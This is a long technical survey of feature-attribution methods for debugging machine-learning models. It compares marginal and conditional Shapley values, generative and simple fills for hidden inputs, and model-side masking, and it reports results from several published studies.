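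$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Here $Y$ is the model's output, not the outcome in the world, and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of a patient or machine from the numbers that go into the program. Age and blood pressure may affect each other in the patient's body, but in the program they are separate numbers, and anyone can change one without changing the other. A debugger therefore doesn't need to know how the true features influence each other, only that the inputs cause the output.

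Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion through an axiom they call Dummy. It requires zero attribution for any feature that never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have. Marginal values satisfy the axiom, but conditional values don't, since they give sensor B 0.25 under "A alone".

The violation can be large. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model outputs $y^2$ and ignores $x$. In nearly all cases, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, and the average output is 2.5. In one very rare case, $x$ and $y$ are both 5 and the output is 25, which is 22.5 above that average. Either value is enough to identify this case, so the conditional method divides the 22.5 equally between the two features and attributes 11.25 to $x$. They also trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven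 still received nonzero conditional attributions.

This is consistent with the guarantee that Shapley values give nothing to a feature that never changes the output, because the guarantee applies to the output of the value function $v$, not of the model $f$. Under the conditional value function, adding B to an empty coalition raises the value from 0.5 to 1 even if the model never reads B, because B reveals what A is.

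The argument for using marginal values in debugging is that a deployed model will respond to whatever input it receives. If a faulty form or a broken sensor produces a strange input, the output may have serious consequences even though the training data did not constrain it. An engineer looking for that fault needs to know which inputs the program responds to, and would waste time investigating a column it never reads.

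### The case against untrained outputs

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead ask what someone would expect the model to output if they knew only some of the features. The conditional average is the best guess under squared error, the usual measure. For example, someone who sees only that sensor A reads 1 can be certain that the alarm is sounding, whichever of the four models is running. The marginal value for "A and B" is 0.5, which is a poor guess because it includes cases where the sensors disagree, and they never do.

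Christopher Frye and colleagues, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add that marginal values don't even provide a controlled study of how a model depends on its inputs. Computing them requires running the model on inputs unlike its training data, where it may behave wildly. The paper calls this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem. A large attribution could then come from a single absurd output, such as the regression's valuation of a house at about −1,000.

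They also show that marginal values can conceal a dependence. If the other features determine a person's sex, a developer can replace every use of the sex column in a model with a formula based on those features. The new model makes the same decisions about real people, but its marginal attribution for sex is zero. "A alone" and "B alone" are such a pair because B can replace A in every real case.

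Frye and colleagues tried this on census data with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They fine-tuned the network with a penalty for depending on sex, and the fine-tuned network agreed with the original on 98.5% of the data. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite lesson about fairness. If a model ignores a sensitive feature, as required, conditional values may still give that feature credit and make the model look biased. Both concerns are justified. The conditional value for sex measures how much a person's sex reveals about the output, while the marginal value measures how the output responds to changes in the sex column. Neither value shows whether the model's use of other features correlated with sex is legitimate.

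In another experiment, Frye and colleagues knew the right explanation in advance. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all 20 features were close to the same number, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were close to one of these numbers and the remaining 15 were close to the other. An isolation forest model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy. An explanation counted as correct if the first five features received the five largest Shapley values. Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

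The marginal method went wrong because it mixed features from cases near 0 with features from cases near 1, which created new outliers. But these mixtures are unusual, so the forest arguably flagged them correctly. The experiment therefore shows that marginal values can be a poor explanation of what makes a case unusual, but it is weaker evidence that the model's outputs were garbage.

Conditional values have a cost of their own. As a model approaches the true probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, Frye and colleagues prove, its conditional value function approaches

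$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) \to p(y \mid x_S)$$

which no longer contains the model. They confirmed this on survey data with a random forest that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional values of the single original forest. This is useful for learning which features predict LSD use. A person who wants to find a peculiarity of one particular forest gets less from it.

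### Why experiments have not settled the dispute

Each side has tested its method against a standard that assumes its own definition of a feature's contribution. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the true contribution of feature $j$ to be its coefficient times the distance of $x_j$ from its average. Marginal values came much closer to this than conditional ones, but for a linear model this quantity is the marginal Shapley value. Aas and colleagues took conditional values as the truth and reported that methods that assume independent features can be very wrong, even for a linear model.

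Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the difference with the linear model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. At the point (1, 1, 1), the marginal values are the coefficients, (1, 2, 3). If all features are normally distributed and the second and third have correlation $\rho$, the conditional values are $(1,\ 2 + \rho/2,\ 3 - \rho/2)$. At a correlation of 1, the second and third features get 2.5 each.

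Linear models are also an easy case for marginal values. Their outputs change at a constant rate even far from the data, so they do not produce the erratic outputs that concern Frye and colleagues.

### What people expect an attribution to show

Hase and colleagues make a different argument against out-of-distribution inputs. In their view, when replacing features changes a single trained model's prediction, the replacement is clearly the cause. They therefore reject a common objection, which they trace to the paper that introduced ROAR, that nobody can tell whether a masked input lowers a model's confidence because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

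Their own objection is that the resulting attributions are "socially misaligned", a term from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. It describes an explanation that conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. The argument has three steps:

1. People expect an attribution to show how a model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision.
2. On inputs unlike the training data, the model had nothing to learn from, so its outputs depend heavily on its random seed and its prior. The prior here means the tendencies that a model has before it sees any data.
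3. Attributions based on those outputs therefore reflect factors that people do not expect them to reflect.

In one example, a BERT model learns to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a single mask token, which never appeared in the task's training data. Every attribution therefore depends on one output that that data did not determine.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "table" 0.50. If it gives the mask token 0.90, the attributions are 0.05 for "good" and −0.40 for "table". If another training run gives the mask token 0.20 and everything else stays the same, they become 0.75 and 0.30. "Table" now seems to support a positive label instead of opposing it, although the second model learned nothing different about the word. The two attributions differ by 0.45 in both runs, so the words'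 ranking does not change.

The rejection of the older objection is only partly convincing. Replacing a feature certainly caused the change in the output, but a replacement both takes information away and adds a fill. A debugger can partly separate these effects in a fixed model by hiding the same features in several ways. Hase and colleagues did this themselves when they compared ways to remove the same tokens, and only the method of removal can explain the gaps in accuracy they found. But a debugger cannot measure the effect of the lost information by itself, because no fill is known to add nothing. The remaining ambiguity is therefore about what "removed" means, not about what the model did.

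The claim about what people expect is plausible, but Hase and colleagues did not survey anyone. By "people" they mean those who have heard the standard description of attributions as identifying features "important" to a decision, and they accept that groups may interpret this differently. An engineer about to deploy a particular network may want to know everything about it, including behavior that depends on its random seed.

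The second step has better support. Hooker and colleagues' small networks disagreed sharply on inputs unlike the training data, as did Carter and colleagues' ResNet-18s on pictures reduced to a few pixels. But the influence of seeds and priors is a matter of degree. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that both also affect outputs on familiar inputs, and no network could label a new photograph without some prior tendency to generalise. On familiar inputs, though, training pushes all runs toward the same answers, and we can use test data to check whether they reach them.

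This suggests checking attributions by training the same model several times and comparing them across runs. If the runs agree on real inputs but their attributions differ, the attributions are weak evidence of what the model learned from the data, though they may still describe each run correctly.

### Compromises

Two methods try to keep the marginal function's focus on the model without relying on outputs for unrealistic inputs. The first is ManifoldShap, from Taufiq and colleagues. It sets the kept features by intervention, draws the others from the whole data set, and discards any combination outside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$:

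$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in \mathcal{Z}]$$

The region might contain all inputs above a certain density. For an 80-year-old patient, ManifoldShap draws blood pressures from the whole population, not just other 80-year-olds, but leaves out those implausible at 80. Correlations within the plausible region therefore affect the result less than they affect conditional values. A larger region brings the scores closer to the marginal ones but includes more outputs that the data do not support.

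Taufiq and colleagues tested this on a function that returned $x_1$ and ignored $x_2$, where the two features had a correlation of 0.85. They then changed the function by adding $5x_2$ outside a region that held about 99.9% of the data. The table shows how often each method ranked the irrelevant $x_2$ above $x_1$ in 500 cases:

| Method | Original function | Changed function |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | More than 50% |
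| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

For the original function, the conditional method made this mistake in more than 30% of cases.

They also built classifiers for two data sets, one about criminal defendants and one about crime in US communities. On realistic inputs the classifiers used only race, and on unrealistic ones they used only two made-up columns correlated with race. Marginal and conditional values both ranked a made-up column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked a made-up column first. These tests favour ManifoldShap, though. The researchers altered each model only outside the estimated region, which ManifoldShap excludes, whereas in practice nobody knows where a model's outputs stop being sensible.

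The second method is JBshap, short for Joint Baseline Shapley. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiply the model's output by the density of the data at the masked input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

Here $x'$ is a fixed reference and $p$ is the density, so outputs on rare inputs get little weight. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies the axioms they propose. One axiom limits how much the value can change when the model changes in regions of low density.

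They also show that conditional values can fail this requirement. The conditional average divides by the density of the kept values, so if those values are rare, outputs on rare inputs can carry a lot of weight. This does not contradict Frye and colleagues, whose guarantee covers models that agree on all the data, including the rare cases.

Yeh and colleagues trained a sex-biased network on census data, then fine-tuned it to hide the bias on unrealistic inputs. Its predictions stayed the same for over 99% of the test cases. The marginal attribution for sex became negative. The conditional attribution fell by more than half with both of the estimation methods they used, although for one method they had altered the estimating network instead of the model. JBshap's attribution fell only slightly.

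The drawback is that JBshap explains the product of the output and the density, not the output itself. Taufiq and colleagues give the example of a model $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$ with two independent, normally distributed features. The density is proportional to $e^{-x_1^2/2}\,e^{-x_2^2/2}$, so the first feature cancels out of the product. JBshap therefore gives the first feature no credit, although it is the only one the model uses.

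Yeh and colleagues' own results on 50 ImageNet photographs fit this criticism. In a deletion test, where a smaller area under the curve is better, JBshap scored better than single-reference Shapley values on the product (0.207 against 0.270) but worse on the model's output (0.549 against 0.504).

Neither method distinguishes the four alarm models. ManifoldShap returns (0.25, 0.25) for all four models if its region contains only the two real cases, and JBshap returns the same values with (0, 0) as the reference. No refinement could change this, because the models differ only on inputs that both methods ignore. A method must either use outputs that the data did not determine or give the same attribution to all models that agree on the data.

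### Letting the purpose decide

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither value function is right in general. Marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data", so the choice depends on whether someone wants to understand the model or the data. Chen and colleagues illustrate each case with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The marginal ranking lowered the log odds much more. This result was almost certain in advance, because the marginal value of a feature in a linear model is exactly the change that results from setting it to its average.

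The second experiment was about a mechanism in nature. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. Giving credit to genes that the regression dropped violates the Dummy axiom, but it helped here because those genes could still be true causes. Chen and colleagues note that marginal values can serve the same purpose when used with an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight across correlated genes.

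Debugging is usually about the model, so this rule favours marginal values. But "true to the model" is too broad a goal to determine which inputs to try. A debugger could accurately report the model's output for a house with impossible features, and the report would still be irrelevant to someone who wants to know why the model misprices real houses.

### Three debugging tasks

**Predicting failure when a sensor is lost.** For this task, the model's response to the unnatural input is exactly what an engineer needs to know. Once sensor A fails, disagreements between the sensors will occur, and the alarm will do whatever the model returns. The fill should therefore be the value that a broken sensor would really send. A sensor stuck at 0 and one stuck at 1 cause different failures:

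| Model | Real danger, A stuck at 0 | No danger, A stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Missed alarm | Correct |
| A or B | Correct | False alarm |
| A alone | Missed alarm | False alarm |
| B alone | Correct | Correct |

Conditional Shapley values show none of this, and marginal ones do not distinguish between the first two rows. The best approach is to run the model on each expected fault and report the outputs without averaging them into attributions.

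A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere, such as snow in photographs of wolves. If every training wolf stands in snow, conditional values will give credit to both the animal and the snow, even if the model uses only one of them. Finding out which one it uses requires an intervention. But if covering the snow with a grey patch changes the answer, the cause may be the patch itself. A photograph of a wolf on grass avoids this problem because only its background is unusual. Masking can suggest which photographs to collect.

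Conditional values are more useful when the developers left the suspected shortcut out of the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index, which the model did not use, in the explanation, it received conditional credit because it is correlated with the other features. This kind of result can reveal that a model has indirect access to a sensitive attribute, but it does not prove that the model exploits the attribute. A simple table of correlations may also reveal indirect access.

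**Explaining a decision to the person affected.** A rejected loan applicant may ask what to change. This question is about the lender's model, so crediting a column the model doesn't use would be useless. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that only changeable features receive credit. The altered application should also be one a real person could submit. For example, paying off a debt may reduce savings, and a method that changes one column at a time will miss this. Taufiq and colleagues describe a version of Shapley values, proposed by Heskes and colleagues in 2020, that accounts for such effects between real features but requires knowing what causes what.

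The applicant may instead ask whether their sex affected the decision. A marginal attribution of zero is weak evidence that it did not, especially if the lender supplies it, because the census experiments show that fine-tuning can produce a zero while leaving almost every decision unchanged. A conditional attribution above zero is also inconclusive, since it may only reflect a correlation between sex and income. Comparing the model's decisions on real applications from men and women with similar finances would give more direct evidence. This needs no masked inputs, but someone still has to decide which financial differences justify a different decision.

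## Can the removed part be replaced with something realistic?

A debugger can often replace the removed part with something realistic, and the resulting attributions usually do somewhat better in tests than those made with grey patches or zeros. However, they then also depend on the model that generates the replacement. Using a realistic replacement also commits the debugger to a value function. If the replacement is drawn from what plausibly accompanies the visible part, the scores estimate conditional values, which can credit features that the model being debugged never uses.

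### Averaging over plausible words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, replace a word with each word that could plausibly stand in its place, run the classifier on every version and average the outputs:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(y \mid x_{-i}, w)\; p(w \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$, and $w$ runs over the vocabulary. The first factor is the classifier's output with $w$ in the gap. The second is the probability of $w$ in that position, which comes from the language model BERT. The token's attribution is the resulting drop in the log odds of the predicted class:

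$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(y \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x_{-i})}{1 - p(y \mid x_{-i})}$$

In one example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which gives the comma a score of 2.5 even though it expresses no sentiment. Replacing it with "a" gives a probability of 0.977 and a score of only 0.13. Replacing it with "not" lowers the classifier's probability to 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it changes the average by only about 0.001.

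BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so the full sum takes that many runs for each token in the text. Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 1 in 100,000. This leaves 791 candidates on average and hardly changes the scores (a correlation of 0.9999 with the full sum). A cutoff of 1 in 1,000 leaves only 33, with a correlation of 0.993.

When BERT's suggestions replaced the removed words in film reviews, neutral words received an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when zeros replaced them. The ten highest-scoring tokens included 72% of the words that people had tagged as matching the sentiment, up from 64%. In a deletion test, the area under the curve fell from 0.528 to 0.497, where lower is better. That gain is small, and the test also filled its gaps with BERT's suggestions. Hase and colleagues found that averaging over plausible words left classifiers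 less accurate than using a mask token did.

The choice of language model also affects the scores. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews and kept the classifier the same, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. Someone who used the general version of BERT might have concluded that the classifier treats "movie" as praise.

### Generated image regions

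An image region has far too many possible contents to list, so a debugger has to sample them from a generative model. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, do this with a method called FIDO, which looks for the smallest part of a picture that preserves the classifier's answer:

1. Give each pixel a probability of being kept, starting at 0.5.
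2. Draw random masks from these probabilities.
3. Have the generator fill the hidden pixels to match the visible ones.
4. Run the classifier on the completed pictures.
5. Adjust the probabilities to keep the score of the class high with as few original pixels as possible, and repeat from step 2.

In symbols, the search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[-s(z \odot x + (1 - z) \odot \hat{x}) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\bigr]$$

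where $z$ is the mask, $\hat{x}$ is the generated content, $s$ is the log odds of the class, $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the number of pixels kept and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. The final probabilities are the attribution. In 2018 the search took about a minute per picture on one graphics processor.

Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fills on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. One measure crops each photograph to the highlighted area, enlarges the crop, and gives a lower, better score when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it. The strongest generator scored −0.02, and the average colour scored 0.84. But the same generator had the worst localisation error, which is the share of photographs in which a box around the highlighted pixels fails to match the labelled object. Its error was 57.0%, compared with 53.1% for the average colour and 46.9% for a box placed in the middle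 of every photograph. Chang and colleagues argue that FIDO highlights only the few pixels the classifier needs, which need not span the whole object.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added an in-painter, a network that completes missing parts of photographs, to three existing methods. These were occlusion with a sliding grey patch, LIME with grey superpixels, and MP2, a version of Fong and Vedaldi's mask search that blurs the hidden region. For ImageNet, the results were as follows (lower is better in every column):

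| Method | Localisation error, simple fill | Localisation error, in-painting | Deletion test, simple fill | Deletion test, in-painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The gains from in-painting are consistent but modest. Even with in-painting, occlusion hardly did better than drawing a box around the entire photograph, which gives a localisation error of just under 40%. The deletion test replaced pixels with grey, so the in-painting methods did not benefit from using the same fill as the test.

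In-painting also made predictions less concentrated in a few classes. About 20.5% of LIME's grey copies were labelled jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). With in-painting, the labels were spread almost evenly. In-painting also made LIME's explanations vary less between random seeds on average, although grey fill gave more stable explanations for photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

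Agarwal and Nguyen tested how thoroughly each fill removes an object by covering the bird in each of 1,000 photographs. The classifier Inception-v3 still named the right species in 26.4% of them after blurring, 13.3% after greying, 8.9% after in-painting and 4.4% after filling with random noise. Noise removed the bird most thoroughly but produced the least natural pictures, so a more thorough fill isn't necessarily more realistic.

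The two groups disagree about what the generator should fill. Chang and colleagues prefer to keep a small region and generate the rest. They argue that a search for a small region to replace can too easily find artefacts that push the classifier towards any of the 999 other classes. Agarwal and Nguyen prefer to replace the object, because the in-painter in both studies learned to fill holes in a scene, not to generate a scene around an object. Given only a bird, it put feathers and beaks in the background. Both objections are sound, but the second depends on the generator. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) keeps FIDO's search but replaces the generator with knockoffs, which are synthetic features that imitate the correlations among the real ones. Its rationale is that generative fills constrain the pictures too strongly.

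### Estimating conditional Shapley values

To compute Shapley values, the debugger needs a realistic average for every coalition of features. Few rows of a table share even three or four exact values, so there may be no real cases to average. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* proposes two solutions.

The generative way trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, to complete partly hidden rows. For each coalition $S$, the debugger draws $K$ completions and averages the model's outputs:

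$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, \hat{x}^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

The supervised way generates nothing. It trains a second network $g$ to predict, from a partly hidden row, what the original model outputs for the complete row:

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\bigr]$$

The best prediction under squared error is the conditional average, so $g(x_S)$ estimates $v(S)$ in a single run. Frye and colleagues describe this version as faster and more stable but less flexible, because it produces no completed rows to inspect or reuse.

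They compared conditional and marginal values for a network that classified abalone, a kind of shellfish, as younger or older. Its inputs included four weights and three lengths, all closely correlated. Averaged over the data, Shapley values should divide the model's accuracy among the features. The marginal values gave one feature a large negative share, as if it made the model worse, and the conditional values were drastically different. In a smaller artificial example, the negative share came from combinations of feature values that rarely occur, and the conditional shares were all positive. Tree SHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models, does not solve the problem, since its values roughly followed the marginal ones on the drug-use survey.

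Yeh and colleagues object to both estimators. They prove that the supervised network's best possible fit to a finite data set is the average over rows that match the kept values exactly. Suppose no two rows share a value in any column. Any single value then identifies its row, so $v(S) = f(x)$ for every coalition except the empty one. Whichever feature arrives first gets all the credit, and over all orders each of the $d$ features receives

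$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - \bar f}{d}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output. With an output of 0.9, an average of 0.5 and four features, every feature scores 0.1, whatever the model does. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that strong regularisation, which stops a network from memorising its data, may prevent this. Their objection to the autoencoder is that its samples may change the values that are supposed to stay fixed. Sampling also takes about 10 to 100 runs of the model per coalition, where a fixed fill takes one.

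### Perturbing at right angles to the data

Vu, Mai and Thai (2025), in *EMaP*, add a little noise to the input instead of replacing part of it. They assume that real inputs lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input itself. EMaP estimates a flat piece of this surface around the input and subtracts the part of the noise that runs along it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon - \mathrm{Proj}(\varepsilon)$$

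The remaining noise is at right angles to the surface, which better preserves the distances between data points. For example, if two points are one unit apart, moving each 0.1 towards the other shortens the distance to 0.8, but moving them 0.1 in opposite directions at right angles to the line between them lengthens it only to 1.02. Vu and colleagues prove that, for small enough noise, the worst distortion from noise along the surface is at least as large as any distortion from noise at right angles to it.

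They tested EMaP inside LIME. On four sets of product reviews, it was more accurate than ordinary LIME at recovering the words that a logistic regression used. When they erased the 20% of pixels that each method scored highest, EMaP did much better than LIME on pictures of clothing but no better on handwritten digits. EMaP's inputs were also harder to detect for classifiers trained to spot artificial ones. An explanation took about 1.3 to 1.5 seconds with EMaP, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 with ordinary LIME, and EMaP also needed about four minutes of preparation for 60,000 images.

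However, the noise had a radius of only 0.001 for text and 0.0001 for images, on a scale where each input runs from 0 to 1. EMaP therefore measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes, not what happens when a word or an object disappears.

It also moves inputs in exactly the directions in which real data do not vary. In the alarm system, where the two sensors always agree, it would raise A while lowering B. Vu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because only such moves reveal the angle at which a model's decision boundary crosses the data. But the training data do not determine that angle.

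### Using only real cases

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, avoid altered inputs altogether. Their method, DFAX, runs the classifier on unmodified data and groups the cases by predicted class. For each feature $s$, it compares how common the input's value is in its own class and in all the others:

$$I_s = \hat p_s(x_s \mid \text{same predicted class}) - \hat p_s(x_s \mid \text{other classes})$$

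For example, if a patient's blood pressure has an estimated density of 0.30 among patients whom the model labels high-risk and 0.05 among the rest, its score is 0.25.

Across ten data sets, DFAX had an average deletion score (lower is better) of 0.324, compared with 0.460 for the best competing method and 0.571 for random attributions. It was also the fastest on all three data sets for which Li and Ting report running times. But the deletion test replaced features with random noise. Li and Ting argue that this is acceptable because the noise enters only the evaluation, not the explanation. However, they also maintain that a model's outputs on unnatural inputs are irrelevant to how it works, and if so, those outputs are a poor standard for judging explanations.

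DFAX also scores features one at a time. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Each switch is on in half the cases of each class, so both switches score zero, although together they determine the output. Like conditional Shapley values, DFAX gives all four alarm models the same scores. It is therefore better for describing which values typically go with a prediction than for finding which inputs a program reads.

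### Regenerating video in place of deletion

A newer approach passes the whole input through a generator and changes only the description that guides the generator. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) applies this approach to models that detect crimes and accidents in surveillance footage. Its method, ETU, regenerates the numerical features that these models take as input, not the pixels.

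ETU first predicts a graph of the agents in a video, their actions and the outcomes, such as police officers, an arrest and a person under restraint. It learned to do this from graphs written by a vision-language model. It then adds noise to the video's features, and a diffusion model removes the noise under the guidance of the graph. To test an event, ETU repeats this with part of the graph missing and compares the detector's performance on the two regenerated versions:

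$$\Delta_m = \Phi(\hat{x}_{\text{full}}) - \Phi(\hat{x}_m)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the detector's performance over the whole data set, and $\hat{x}_m$ is the version regenerated with part $m$ missing. Both versions have gone through the generator, so any general damage it causes largely cancels out.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev measured performance by AUC, which shows how well a detector ranks anomalous frames above normal ones. For six detectors on one set of features, the losses were:

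| Change | AUC points lost |
|---|---|
| Regeneration with the complete graph | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| Removal of the agents, actions and outcomes that form complete chains | 4.23 to 6.78 |
| Removal of equally many random entries | −1.45 to 1.13 |

The random removals changed the features about as much as the targeted ones, so the size of the change does not explain the difference. Simply deleting the largest tenth of the feature values caused a loss of 3.50 to 15.37 points, which is comparable or larger but cannot be traced to an event.

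They also trained a second generator explicitly to make targeted removals look different from the original. With this generator, random removals lowered the detectors' performance by 9.56 to 42.48 points, and targeted removals caused a clearly larger drop for only one of the six detectors. Training a generator to produce a contrast can therefore create the effect that the test is supposed to measure.

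ETU's generator learned only to reconstruct features, but the graph encoder learned to separate targeted removals from the original. Without that training, targeted and random removals had the same small effect. The result therefore still depends on how the researchers trained the editing tool, and also on the source of the graphs, since three vision-language models agreed little on which agents, actions and outcomes belonged together.

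### When the replacement misleads

Medical scans show how much can depend on the generator. In Chang and colleagues' slides about FIDO, part of an image suggests cancer, and the alternative is the same part in its usual colour. But healthy tissue is not the only plausible alternative. Suppose a classifier gives a scan a 0.95 probability of showing a tumour. The debugger hides the tumour but leaves the swelling around it. With healthy tissue in the gap, the classifier's output is 0.10, and with a different tumour it is 0.93. Three generators would give these attributions:

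| What the generator draws | Average output | Attribution of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Always another tumour | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| A tumour 70% of the time, healthy tissue 30% | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Always healthy tissue | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Every row uses the same classifier, scan and hidden region. Someone could conclude from the first result that the classifier ignores the tumour, when the generator has merely put one back. The second result could be the correct conditional value if 70% of real scans with such swelling contain a tumour, but a debugger that draws only one sample from that generator would report either 0.02 or 0.85. The third shows the effect of replacing the tumour with healthy tissue, which is probably what a doctor wants to know, but healthy tissue inside a ring of swelling may be unrealistic.

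In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, covering part of a freight car with a grey patch lowered the classifier's probability for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. When an in-painter filled the same area instead, it restored the missing part of the car, so the probability fell less.

Rare cases create a further problem. Suppose the hidden tumour is of a rare kind that the classifier mostly misses, with an output of 0.30. A generator trained on few such tumours may replace it with a common one, which raises the output to 0.93. The region's attribution is then −0.63, as if the tumour were evidence of health. That score is correct relative to a common tumour, but it would mislead anyone who thought the tumour had been replaced with healthy tissue.

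Chang and colleagues acknowledge that FIDO is only as good as its generator and expect it to improve as generators do. Speed has already improved. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, use a diffusion model to make small edits that change a classifier's prediction, and report that it runs more than 30 times faster than their baseline. A better generator will paste fewer beaks into the background, but it may also be better at restoring a removed tumour. The person debugging the model has to specify what should replace the tumour to prevent this.

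### When a simple fill is good enough

A simple fill is good enough when its value is common in that position. Black works reasonably well for handwritten digits on a black background, though erasing part of an 8 can produce a 3. In a table with independent columns, a value drawn from another row is already realistic.

Grey superpixels may be enough for a coarse question, such as where the main object in a photograph is. Using in-painting instead lowered LIME's localisation error by only 1.5 percentage points. Grey is less suitable for testing whether a classifier relies on the background, because the grey areas can themselves change the prediction. Noisy linear imputation, which fills pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise, takes little computation and is a middle option between a flat colour and a generator.

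A practical approach is to try two or three simple fills first. If the same features rank highest each time, a generator may add little, although the fills could still share an error caused by the mask's outline. If the rankings differ, a generator is worth using, provided it was trained on data like the input under study and someone checks its output.

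## Can the model be changed so that it handles missing parts?

Developers can change a model so that its calculations exclude the hidden region, or train a model on masked inputs from the start. Someone who can't alter the model can train a second one to stand in for it, or correct its outputs after each run. Correcting the outputs takes the fewest resources and removes most of the measured bias in tests, but it can't recover information that the model has lost. It may also hide a loss of evidence that the debugger needed to see.

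### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi designed layer masking to give convolutional networks something like the token dropping of vision transformers. The method keeps the network's weights and needs no retraining. Each layer receives the mask along with its usual input and handles them as follows:

1. Set all hidden positions to zero.
2. Fill a narrow band just inside the hidden region. Each hidden position at the edge takes the average of its visible neighbours, then the next row inwards takes the average of its own neighbours, until the band is as wide as the layer's filter. This is called neighbour padding.
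3. Apply the layer's filters as usual.
4. Update the mask for the next layer. An output position counts as visible if at least one visible input contributed to it.

A position stays visible after two branches of the network join only if it was visible in both. Near the end, the network normally averages each feature over the whole picture, but layer masking averages over only the visible positions.

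The padding prevents false edges. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and the last visible pixel is 100. If the hidden region is black, the filter returns −100, as if the scene contained a sharp boundary. With neighbour padding, the first hidden pixel is also 100 and the filter returns 0. The rule in step 4 keeps the visible area from shrinking. If each layer discarded every output that touched the hidden region, little of the picture would be left after a few layers.

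A ResNet-50 with layer masking still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly when half of each photograph's 16 by 16 squares were removed at random. Its predictions also stayed spread over many classes, with an average entropy of 5.65 over all amounts of masking, compared with 2.57 when the removed squares were replaced with black.

Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed the 20 squares that LIME ranked highest and measured how many photographs the network still classified correctly, so lower accuracy is better. Accuracy was 70.1% when LIME had used black squares, 60.9% with grey ones and 33.4% with layer masking. The test painted the removed squares grey, so layer masking did not benefit from using the same fill as the test.

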